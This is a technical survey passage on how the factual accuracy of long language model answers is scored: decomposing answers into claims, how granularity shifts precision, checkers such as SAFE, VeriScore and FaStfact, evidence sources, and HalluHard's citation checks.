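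The error is smaller when either percentage is close to 100. For Wang and colleagues' unsteered Llama model, the share of answers that were both true and informative must lie between 39.6% and 49.4%, and the product is 44.6%. The range is wider for a Qwen model that Zhan and colleagues steered with their own method. Its answers were true 80.6% of the time and informative 39.8% of the time, so the share that were both could be anything from 20.4% to 39.8%, and the product of 32.1% does not narrow that range.

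Lin and colleagues also report a score called "truth*info", but they multiply the two scores for each answer before averaging. "I have no comment" contributes 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 if the question is answerable, so a model cannot gain much by combining refusals with informative falsehoods. GPT-3 scored 0.253 on this measure with the "helpful" prompt and 0.186 with the default one. An evaluator who has both labels for each answer can avoid the problem altogether by counting the answers that are both true and informative, as Nakano and colleagues did.

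### Why a strict verdict penalises length

Under TruthfulQA's definition, one false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. Suppose each claim has a probability p of being true, and errors are independent of one another. The probability that an answer of n claims contains no errors is then:

P(no errors) = pⁿ

The table gives this probability in percent.

| Accuracy per claim | 1 claim | 20 claims | 50 claims |
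|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 36 | 8 |
| 98% | 98 | 67 | 36 |
| 99% | 99 | 82 | 61 |

If a model wrote 50 claims per answer with 95% accuracy, 92% of its answers would fail because they contained at least one false claim, even though the average answer would have only 2.5. To pass half the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 98.6%. The verdict also depends on length, so it can't isolate accuracy when models write different amounts, as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did for the biographies in Tu and colleagues' study. Their answers averaged 41 and about 68 claims. If both models were 95% accurate, 12% of answers at the shorter length would be free of errors, compared with 3% at the longer length.

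Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation between errors in neighbouring claims, but errors are also concentrated in answers about harder subjects. Suppose a model is 99% accurate on half of its subjects and 91% accurate on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but about 31% of its 50-claim answers would be free of errors, rather than 8%. Nearly all of the error-free answers would be about the easier subjects.

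The informativeness label does not offset the truth label's penalty on long answers. Once an answer has enough detail to count as informative, further true claims earn no credit, but each added claim increases the risk that the whole answer will be labeled false. A model trained or selected on these two labels would therefore score best by giving only one or two details that are likely to be true.

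Zhan and colleagues soften the rule by counting only significant false claims. If one in five false claims is significant, a model with 95% accuracy makes a significant error in 1% of its claims, and 61% of its 50-claim answers pass instead of 8%. The result depends heavily on which errors the judge considers significant, and two judges could easily disagree about that. Wang and colleagues' comparison with reference answers reduces the penalty further, but it can pass an answer with false details if the main point is right.

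### When one verdict is enough

A single verdict works well for short answers that make one main point. In TruthfulQA, about 80% of the answers that people evaluated closely matched a reference answer, so raters mostly had to recognise statements the researchers had already checked. Few long answers will match a reference so closely, because there are many ways to select and combine the details.

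A strict verdict also makes sense if one error would make the whole answer unsafe to use. Instructions for preparing an infusion might contain 20 steps, and a wrong dose could harm a patient even if the other 19 steps were right. Here, the low pass rate for long answers reflects a real risk.

An overall judgement can also show which of two answers people prefer. Nakano and colleagues had people compare WebGPT's long answers with answers written by people using the same web browser. The questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. Raters considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness together, and could use the references to check facts. They preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. This is evidence about overall quality, but an answer could win by being clearer or more useful despite containing more false claims.

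## Splitting the answer into claims that can be checked

To calculate factual precision, an evaluator first has to split the answer into claims, which researchers call decomposition. How the evaluator splits the answer can change the score by ten points or more, even when nobody disputes any of the facts.

### From sentences to claims

Suppose a model gives this answer to a question about Marie Curie:

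"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 physics Nobel with her husband and Becquerel, and won the chemistry prize in 1911. She was the first woman to teach at Oxford."

Only the last sentence is false, because Curie was the first woman to teach at the University of Paris.

The evaluator, who usually has a language model do this work, first selects the sentences that make a checkable claim. All three sentences qualify, but a closing line such as "Her life is an inspiration" would not. The evaluator then splits the sentences into separate claims. The second sentence reports two prizes, so it yields at least two claims. Next, the evaluator rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, which researchers call decontextualisation. For example, "She won the chemistry prize in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". Finally, the evaluator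 removes duplicates, for instance if the answer mentions Curie's birth in Warsaw twice.

Some systems resolve pronouns and other references before splitting a sentence into claims, rather than after. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to do this. The model is given the user's question and two sentences on either side, and sets the sentence aside if this context doesn't make its references clear. It also identifies how the parts of the sentence relate, for example whether one event caused another, so that the claims can preserve the connection.

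### How FActScore counts claims

Min and colleagues introduced this way of scoring long answers with FActScore in 2023. Their unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They chose this unit over the answer's original sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which has a search engine, for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of claims for each biography, and human annotators revised it. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. This cost about $4 per biography. For an answer y that makes n claims:

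f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / n

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over its answers, excluding refusals. A biography with ten claims therefore affects the average as much as one with fifty. Within a biography, every claim has equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source contains no contradictions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because this combination meets these conditions fairly well.

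InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Min and colleagues' percentages for each label imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the total and so lowered these scores. About 16% of the claims in PerplexityAI's answers were irrelevant, often because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85% and ChatGPT's about 65%. The gap between the two systems would grow from 13 points to about 21, with no change in any annotator's judgement.

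### Which statements count as claims

FActScore's procedure turns everything in a text into claims, which works for biographies because almost every sentence states a fact. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that other long answers mix facts with advice, examples and figures of speech. In one answer, a model explained in simple terms why beetroot is red and compared the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. SAFE, the automatic checker that Wei and colleagues used on LongFact, extracted the comparison as a claim. No source will confirm that a pigment is like a cape, so an accurate answer can lose marks for including a harmless comparison.

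VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time, place or identity needed to make clear what it refers to. The instructions exclude opinions, personal experiences, hypothetical cases, suggestions and advice. The model works through the answer one sentence at a time and also sees the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. FActScore's prompt did not do this. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which cannot be checked without knowing who "he" is.

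VeriScore extracts fewer claims where there is less to check. In answers written by GPT-4, it found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in fictional stories. Song and colleagues also had three raters compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts, and the raters preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The comparison probably favoured VeriScore, because the raters looked for lists with little uncheckable content and the researchers had left out SAFE's last step, which removes claims that are not worth checking, to save time and money. However, Song and colleagues report that this step also removes some verifiable claims.

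Some statements can't be split without losing meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. Splitting this into "Johnson's impeachment set a precedent" and "impeachment is for serious misconduct" loses what the precedent was. VeriScore keeps such statements whole, so its claims tend to be larger than FActScore's. Min and colleagues' annotators listed an average of 34.7 claims per ChatGPT biography. In *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), VeriScore extracted about 23 from each of the same 157 biographies.

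### How finely to split

The Curie answer has a precision of 2/3, or 67%, if each sentence counts as one claim. The table shows two finer ways to divide it.

| Sentence | Four claims | Eight claims |
|---|---|---|
| First | Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | Curie was born in Warsaw. Curie was born in 1867. |
| Second | Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and Becquerel. Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She shared that prize with her husband. She shared that prize with Becquerel. Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Her chemistry prize was for 1911. |
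| Third | Curie was the first woman to teach at Oxford. (false) | Curie was the first woman to teach at Oxford. (false) |
| Precision | 3/4 = 75% | 7/8 = 87.5% |

The answer and the facts are the same in all three cases. The score rises because the true sentences contain more details that can be separated, while the false sentence remains one claim. Suppose every sentence is entirely true or entirely false, and a share s of them are true. If true sentences yield an average of a claims and false ones yield b, then:

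precision = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s))

In the eight-claim list, s is 2/3, a is 3.5 and b is 1, which gives a precision of 87.5%. If a and b were equal, splitting would not change the score. If the evaluator also split the last sentence into "Curie taught at Oxford" and "Curie was the first woman to teach at Oxford", both false, precision would fall to 7/9, or 78%. More detailed splitting can therefore raise or lower the score.

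Splitting also raises the score when sentences mix true and false details, because one error makes the whole sentence fail while most of its claims pass. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers both ways in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 46% of the sentences but 72% of the claims were correct. Part of this gap arose because they removed subjective claims but kept every sentence. The answers contained about five claims per sentence, so if errors occurred independently, only about 19% of the sentences (0.72⁵) would be free of them. The actual figure of 46% suggests that errors cluster in particular sentences, although the model that graded the sentences may also have missed some errors.

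Published methods differ more than the two Curie lists do. Magomere and colleagues had one Llama model split the same sentences from PerplexityAI's biographies using two methods' instructions. It produced 10.8 claims per sentence with FActScore's instructions and 2.5 with VeriScore's. Across six test settings, some of which split whole answers instead of sentences, the averages were 22.9 and 8.3. A third method, DyDecomp, which splits a text only when doing so is likely to help the checker, produced 1.7.

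These differences affect whether a checker reaches the right verdict on a sentence. Magomere and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if all its claims passed, so each extra claim gave the checker another chance to wrongly reject a true sentence. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a true sentence has an 86% chance of passing when split into three claims, but only 57% when split into eleven. They therefore trained their own splitter partly on whether the checker's final verdict was correct. It produced 8.1 claims on average. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported items equal weight, was 71.8%, compared with 69.8% for VeriScore's instructions and 65.5% for FActScore's. The training fitted the splitter to one checker, and another might do better with larger or smaller claims.

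Some evidence also favours small claims. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's grading, the two models agreed on 89–92% of the claims but only 82–85% of the sentences. This is probably because a sentence with both correct and incorrect details is harder to label.

### Claims that lose their context

Smaller claims are more likely to lose the information needed to check them. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes how putting that information back, called decontextualisation, conflicts with splitting because it adds other facts to a claim meant to contain only one. Suppose a system rewrites "She won the chemistry prize in 1911" as "Marie Curie, the first woman to teach at Oxford, won the chemistry prize in 1911". The original claim was true, but the rewritten sentence includes a false claim from elsewhere in the answer. A checker that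 judges the whole sentence will reject it, counting the Oxford error both here and where it first appeared.

Wanner and colleagues give their checker each short claim together with its context, but the checker judges only the claim. They also compared several strategies for splitting, rewriting and checking claims, and found that the choice of strategy affects the factuality scores.

Claimify (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) resolves ambiguous wording while splitting the answer. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, it also comes with three tests of quality: the original text must imply each claim, each claim must make sense alone, and together the claims must cover the checkable content. The sentence about Curie and Oxford above follows from the answer and makes sense alone, so it would pass the first two tests despite the problem it causes for the checker.

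TriQua, Liu and colleagues' own method, stores context separately from the main statement. The main statement consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics). Details such as the year 1903 and the names of the other winners are attached to it as qualifiers. The checker checks the statement and its qualifiers together but marks which parts are wrong. The main statement and each qualifier count as one unit each, so a wrong year would make one of the four units in this example false, whereas VeriScore would reject the entire claim. Under TriQua's rules, the Curie answer could plausibly yield nine units, eight of them true, for a precision of 89%.

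Liu and colleagues compared the methods' scores for the 157 ChatGPT biographies with human annotators' scores. With their main model, Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 percentage points, and VeriScore's by 9.0. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models they tested, but its advantage over VeriScore was always small. Some of that advantage may come from dividing the text about as finely as FActScore, whose claims were the basis for the human scores. TriQua produced about 36 units per biography before removing duplicates, close to the annotators' average of 35. TriQua is therefore a good way to reproduce FActScore's human scores, but these results don't show that FActScore's claims are the right size.

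The extra structure also has drawbacks. On 200 answers to LongFact prompts, a model judge found that 95.4% of TriQua's claims made sense alone, compared with 98.0% of VeriScore's. TriQua's claims did follow from the original text more often, at 98.5% compared with 97.0%. When the researchers read some of the claims themselves, they found that VeriScore sometimes made claims understandable alone by adding context that the text did not contain.

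Another option is to leave most sentences whole. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) selects the checkable sentences, resolves their references and draws a graph of each one, with lines between the people, places, dates and other items that the sentence connects. If every item can be reached from every other in at most three lines, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each connection separately, using the full sentence as context. It combines any connections it cannot confirm into new claims and searches for evidence again. In the Curie answer, the first and third sentences would stay whole. The second could exceed the limit if its graph ran in four lines from Becquerel to the physics prize, Curie, the chemistry prize and 1911.

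Wang and colleagues tested the method on 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers and on two scientific datasets. They calculated an overall score by multiplying coverage (the share of sentences that receive a verdict) by balanced accuracy, which gives each class of sentence equal weight. With GPT-4o mini, ElementCheck scored 52.4% and VeriScore 47.4%. ElementCheck also had the best average with each of the four other models. It checked 17.5 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 33.6 claims.

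Much of the improvement came from coverage. On 2,468 sentences that both ElementCheck and VeriScore covered, their balanced accuracy at separating supported from unsupported sentences was 73.8% and 74.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. ElementCheck did better, by 57.1% to 51.8%, when the checker also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence. The graph contributed little, since balanced accuracy was less than one point lower when the researchers sent the same number of sentences for detailed checking but chose them at random, by length, or by number of items. This suggests that keeping the full sentence available matters more than the rule for deciding when to divide it.

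Splitting may be unnecessary when the text is already short. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on short claims that came with the relevant evidence. With their main model, checking each claim without splitting it gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua and 83.6% for VeriScore. With a smaller model, direct checking's lead over TriQua grew to about four points. Because the test did not require a search, it could not show whether smaller claims make better search queries.

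### Trivial and repeated claims

A splitter can inflate a score by restating one fact in several forms. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a statement about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a source confirms the last claim, the answer earns four points for one piece of information. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", which is true whatever the answer is about.

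Trivial true claims can hide serious errors. If six of an answer's ten substantial claims are true, its precision is 60%. Adding ten trivial true claims would raise it to 80% without correcting any of the errors. A model trained to maximise precision could therefore learn to write obvious statements.

An evaluator can remove any claim that another claim already implies. In the Longwood House example, this would leave only the last and most detailed claim. But if the evidence failed to support "one of the best in the world", the answer would get no credit for correctly calling the house a museum. TriQua removes only exact repetitions. For example, when a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies with the club Corinthians, TriQua extracts each trophy with the qualifier that he played for Corinthians, but counts that qualifier once. Without this removal, the average difference from the human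 scores rose from 8.2 to 8.5 points.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) checks and repairs the whole list of claims before anyone looks for evidence. One rule uses grammar to look for claims that still contain more than one assertion, and another looks for names, dates and numbers lost in the split. A third converts each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.92 as duplicates. The software then splits claims, restores missing details or deletes duplicates. If problems remain, a language model is used once to correct the list. It is used only once because the paper shows that a model's corrections can introduce new faults, whereas the rule for splitting claims never adds violations if the software parses the grammar perfectly.

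The rules reduced the share of claims with more than one assertion by 47–100% in tests with four models, without making the claims less faithful to the original. Tran and colleagues also report that the splits score 15 to 32 points higher on a new meaning-based measure than on one based on shared words. The scores are higher because the new measure gives credit for paraphrases, not because the splitting is better. The similarity rule may delete distinct facts, since "Curie shared the prize with her husband" and "Curie shared the prize with Becquerel" have almost the same wording.

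None of these rules removes a trivial claim that appears only once and contains a single assertion, such as "Warsaw is a place". To remove it, evaluators must judge how informative each claim is, and they can express that judgement as a weight.

### True claims that mislead together

Splitting can also give a misleading answer a perfect score. Suppose a company's chief executive sold her shares before a drug trial unexpectedly failed. A model writes: "The drug trial failed. The chief executive then sold her shares." Both events happened, so if the splitter drops the word "then", both claims are true and the answer's precision is 100%. But the answer wrongly suggests that she sold because of the failure.

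*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark for this kind of deception. To create each example, a language model breaks a correct text into a chronological list of events. The researchers then shuffle the list to one of four difficulty levels, based on how far the events are out of order. The model writes a new text from the shuffled list one event at a time, because it often failed to keep the shuffled order when given the whole list at once. It is told to treat each event as happening after everything already written. The resulting text is fluent and worded much like the original, but tells a false story.

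Such a text is untruthful even under the strict definition, because it asserts a false order of events. The evaluator misses the falsehood because none of the extracted claims states that order. One remedy is to extract relations as separate claims, such as "the chief executive sold her shares after the trial failed". Magomere and colleagues' splitter, which looks for relations of time and cause, could do this when a sentence states the relation. But it processes one sentence at a time, so it may miss an order that the text only implies by its arrangement. ElementCheck has a similar limit, since it judges sentences separately. To catch misleading arrangements, an evaluator would have to compare the order of events in the whole answer with the source.

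### What an audit of the claims can establish

An evaluator can check a splitter's output by hand before relying on it. Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers into claims, and two of the researchers then read 410 claims from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13, or 3.2%, were faithful but could not be understood on their own, for example because they contained a pronoun with no clear referent. The two researchers found only three claims in the answers that the splitter had missed.

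This is good evidence that a capable model can split factual answers without distorting them. The sample is small, and the readers were assessing their own system. But even if the true error rate were several times higher, the errors would rarely change a model's score by more than a point or two. Splitting may work less well on answers with more argument or ambiguity, which are harder to split than lists of facts about an element or a mountain.

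However, the audit can't establish how finely to split an answer. The four-claim and eight-claim lists for the Curie answer would both pass, because every claim matches what the answer states and makes sense once names replace the pronouns, and neither list leaves anything out. Yet their precision differs by 12.5 points, because granularity determines how much each part of the answer can add to the score.

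The best size also depends on what the evaluator will do with the claims. Bouchard and colleagues turned each claim into a question and checked whether the model answered it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" worked badly because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model could name another profession without making an error. The full sentence listing all five professions worked better because it led to a question with one complete answer. But smaller claims are more useful for locating a single wrong detail. Bouchard and colleagues tested only sentences and small claims, and suggest that units between the two may work better for some purposes.

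Anyone comparing models should use the same splitter and instructions for all of them. Scoring the answers again with a coarser or finer split shows whether the ranking depends on how finely the answers are split. If the order of two models changes, the difference between their scores is not good evidence that either one is more accurate.

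## Checking each claim against evidence

After splitting an answer into claims, an evaluator has to look for evidence on each one. Automatic checkers use a model to find relevant text, compare it with the claim and choose a label such as "supported". The label depends on the text the model finds as well as on whether the claim is true, so the same claim can get different labels when it is checked against different sources.

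### How SAFE checks a claim

SAFE, the checker that Wei and colleagues introduced with LongFact, searches the web several times for each claim. To check the last sentence of the Marie Curie answer, "She was the first woman to teach at Oxford," SAFE would first replace "she" with Curie's name. A model would then decide whether the claim is relevant to the question, since SAFE leaves irrelevant claims out of the score. This claim is relevant because the question was about Curie.

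Next, the model writes a search query, such as "first woman to teach at Oxford University". SAFE sends the query to Google through a service called Serper, which returns snippets, short extracts from the pages it finds. The model reads them before it writes the next query. If the first results cover women at Oxford but don't mention Curie, the second query might be "Marie Curie teaching career", which could return a snippet about her post at the University of Paris. After five searches, the model reasons over all the results to decide whether they support the claim, and here it should conclude that they don't.

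*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) considers this method good enough for easy facts that appear in an encyclopedia or other scholarly sources. But after the initial split, each claim needs about eight calls to a model (one to rewrite it, one to test its relevance, five to write queries and one for the verdict) and five searches. An answer with 50 claims would therefore need about 400 calls and 250 searches. Song and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the fixed instructions for rewriting and the relevance test alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that SAFE has the model write out its reasoning at every step, which slows it further.

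### Where the evidence comes from

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia. Researchers who use the same copy of Wikipedia can reproduce each other's results. However, a true claim fails the check if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, which is common for claims about obscure people and recent events.

For well-documented subjects, Wikipedia can give results similar to those of a web search. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that retrieves passages from Wikipedia instead of using Google, to save money. Its counts correlated with the original SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims. The two versions therefore mostly agree on which answers have more unsupported claims, but their counts could still differ, because a checker that found twice as many unsupported claims in every answer would correlate perfectly with the original.

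A web search covers far more subjects, but a checker that reads only snippets can miss the relevant passage. Wan and colleagues put the typical snippet at 20 to 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited a 2016 review for a claim about how leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets described the review only in general terms. A checker that opened the full text found the relevant discussion and accepted the claim. Reading only snippets can also lead a checker to accept a false claim, when an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

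Reading whole pages solves this problem, but a long page can give the model too much irrelevant text. Fan and colleagues' checker typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF at each search step. It then keeps the passages closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total.

If an answer cites its sources, the checker can compare each claim with the source cited for it. This tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true, since the model may cite the wrong paper for a true claim or accurately repeat a paper's mistake. Some evaluators use web pages as well as a given document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checked each claim in a summary against both. A true detail that the model added from memory could pass this test without appearing in the document, so a good score doesn't establish that the summary is faithful to the document.

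The easiest source of evidence to use is what the checking model learned in training. However, it may have learned the same misconceptions as the model it is checking, or nothing about the subject. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". As the title indicates, the models did poorly but could do better with selected evidence. Predicting one of six ratings is harder than deciding whether evidence supports a claim, so the test probably understates how well models would do with simpler labels.

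### Supported, contradicted or not enough evidence

A checker can fail to confirm a claim because the evidence contradicts it or because there is too little evidence either way. SAFE labels both "not supported". ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' method, separates them with the labels "support", "refute" and "not enough information", which come from FEVER, an earlier fact-checking benchmark. ElementCheck also uses "not enough information" when sources conflict and a further search doesn't settle the matter, while FaStfact has a separate label for conflicting evidence. But when they calculate a score, both methods merge the labels for claims that failed.

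Merging them can hide a large difference between two models. Suppose each model makes 50 claims, and the checker labels them as follows:

| | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 0 | 10 |

If S, C and N are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsettled claims, there are two ways to calculate precision:

precision, counting unsettled claims as false = S / (S + C + N)

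precision, leaving unsettled claims out = S / (S + C)

The first formula gives both models a score of 80%. The second gives model A 80% and model B 100%. If the checker's other verdicts are right, model B's true score is from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of its ten unsettled claims are true.

Counting unsettled claims as false penalizes a model that writes accurately about poorly documented subjects. Leaving them out is worse in one respect, because a model can then invent details without lowering its score. If it makes up the name of an obscure composer's piano teacher, for example, probably no page will contradict it. Counting unsettled claims as false is therefore the safer default, provided the evaluator also reports how many there were.

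Telling the two kinds of failure apart is also harder than telling whether a claim passes or fails. Wan and colleagues compared FaStfact's labels with those of human annotators. The exact labels matched for 85.3% of claims, and 92.9% matched when the labels were reduced to "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant", so about half of the disagreements were about why a claim had failed. Agreement was lower for biographies, at 68.7% on the exact labels and 87.5% on the simpler ones. Small differences between models in the number of contradicted claims are therefore weak evidence.

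### Faster checkers

VeriScore is slow, which is why researchers look for shortcuts. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. VeriScore calls a model once per sentence to extract the claims, runs one search per claim, then calls a model once per claim for a verdict. These 60 model and search calls take about 100 seconds, so checking 10,000 answers one after another would take almost 12 days.

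VeriFastScore extracts and checks all the claims in a single call. It uses each unsplit sentence of the answer as a search query and collects the snippets from the top ten results, which gives about 186 snippets per answer. A Llama model with eight billion parameters then takes the answer and all the snippets as input and outputs a list of claims with a label for each. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had already split and labelled. GPT-4o, given three examples instead of this training, found no checkable claims in about 29% of the answers.

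Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, but their average times, about 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, give a speed-up of about 4.5 times. The larger figure may be an average of the speed-ups for individual answers. Most of the speed-up comes from making fewer model calls.

VeriFastScore is useful for ranking models over many answers, but much less reliable for telling a reader which sentence is wrong. When Rajendhran and colleagues compared its scores with VeriScore's, the correlation was 0.94 across 12 language models and 0.80 across individual answers. Of the claims VeriScore found, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label, gave 17.6% a different label and missed 15%. The two checkers disagreed on about one in five of the claims they both found.

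These comparisons treat VeriScore as correct, which it sometimes isn't. For example, VeriScore took a sentence about the challenges of travelling through a rainforest and extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriFastScore correctly attributed the storms to unpredictable weather. Some of the disagreement also comes from different search results, since only 17% of the pages that VeriScore retrieved appeared in VeriFastScore's results. One of the researchers read 401 of VeriFastScore's claims and found that all of them came from the answers, but that VeriFastScore had missed at least one claim in 29% of the 21 answers.

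FaStfact saves time in a different way, by searching only when it needs to. It processes several sentences at once, and the model that extracts each claim also gives it a provisional label from memory. The options are "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" and "unsure". FaStfact accepts the label without a search only if it is one of the first three and the model assigned it a high enough probability:

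C = P(label | claim and instructions) > threshold

FaStfact skips the web search for a claim when a model gives its label a high enough probability. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used a threshold of 0.995, which a model would probably clear for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for the date of a minor treaty. For any claim below the threshold, FaStfact searches the web, downloads whole pages and has a model judge the claim against the relevant parts. Skipping searches saves the most work on answers full of well-known facts. However, a model that has absorbed a common misconception could be very confident in the wrong label, and FaStfact would then skip the search that might have exposed the error.

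Wan and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions with long answers that people had annotated. The table gives the average number of tokens each checker used and its final score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the number of claims.

| Checker | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 0.792 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 |

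FaStfact used about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE and came much closer to the human score, partly because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. It scored biographies too high, at 0.677 compared with the annotators' 0.522. It scored answers on HelloBench, a set of long writing tasks, too low, at 0.774 compared with 0.889. The comparison may also favour FaStfact, because the annotators seem to have corrected its list of claims rather than starting from scratch.

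### HalluHard's two checks

All these checkers look for any evidence that supports a claim. The HalluHard benchmark (Fan et al., February 2026) instead requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim, and tests whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. A model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations and the rest had between 5 and 30, so the set covers both famous and obscure work. The medical questions come from published guidelines. The programming tasks use Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

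In each three-turn conversation, the tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions from another model that plays the user. The tested model sees the whole conversation so far each time it answers. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three non-programming subjects and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. The five-claim limit also keeps long answers from dominating the results.

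In the first check, any journal, year or page number the model gives must match the real record. In the second, the source must support the whole claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one model cited a real paper when it described SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim passed the first check but failed the second, because SimpleQA's designers chose questions whose answers should not change over time.

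Programming answers rarely cite sources, so a model with web search checks the whole answer for invented software packages, functions or installation commands. An answer with even one of these counts as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates in percent for two models with and without web search. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search |
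|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average rate. It helped most with research and medicine, but Claude's rate for programming and GPT-5.2's rate for law rose slightly. The average combines a share of answers for programming with shares of claims for the other subjects.

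HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a paper that doesn't make it, or gets a page number wrong. A hallucination rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of what Claude wrote was false. The rate measures whether readers can rely on the citations, and gives only indirect evidence about truthfulness.

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, a claim fails the second check if its source fails the first, and the instructions for research claims are similar. The last column of the next table uses this rule to estimate how often the content failed when the source was real. All figures are in percent.

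| Model | Source failed | Content failed | Content failed although the source was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 48 |

With web search, both models rarely cited a nonexistent source or gave the wrong details for a real one. But even when the source was real, it did not support about a quarter of Claude's claims and nearly half of GPT-5.2's, so it is no longer enough for readers to check that a source exists. One likely reason for the unsupported claims is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models differ because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers.

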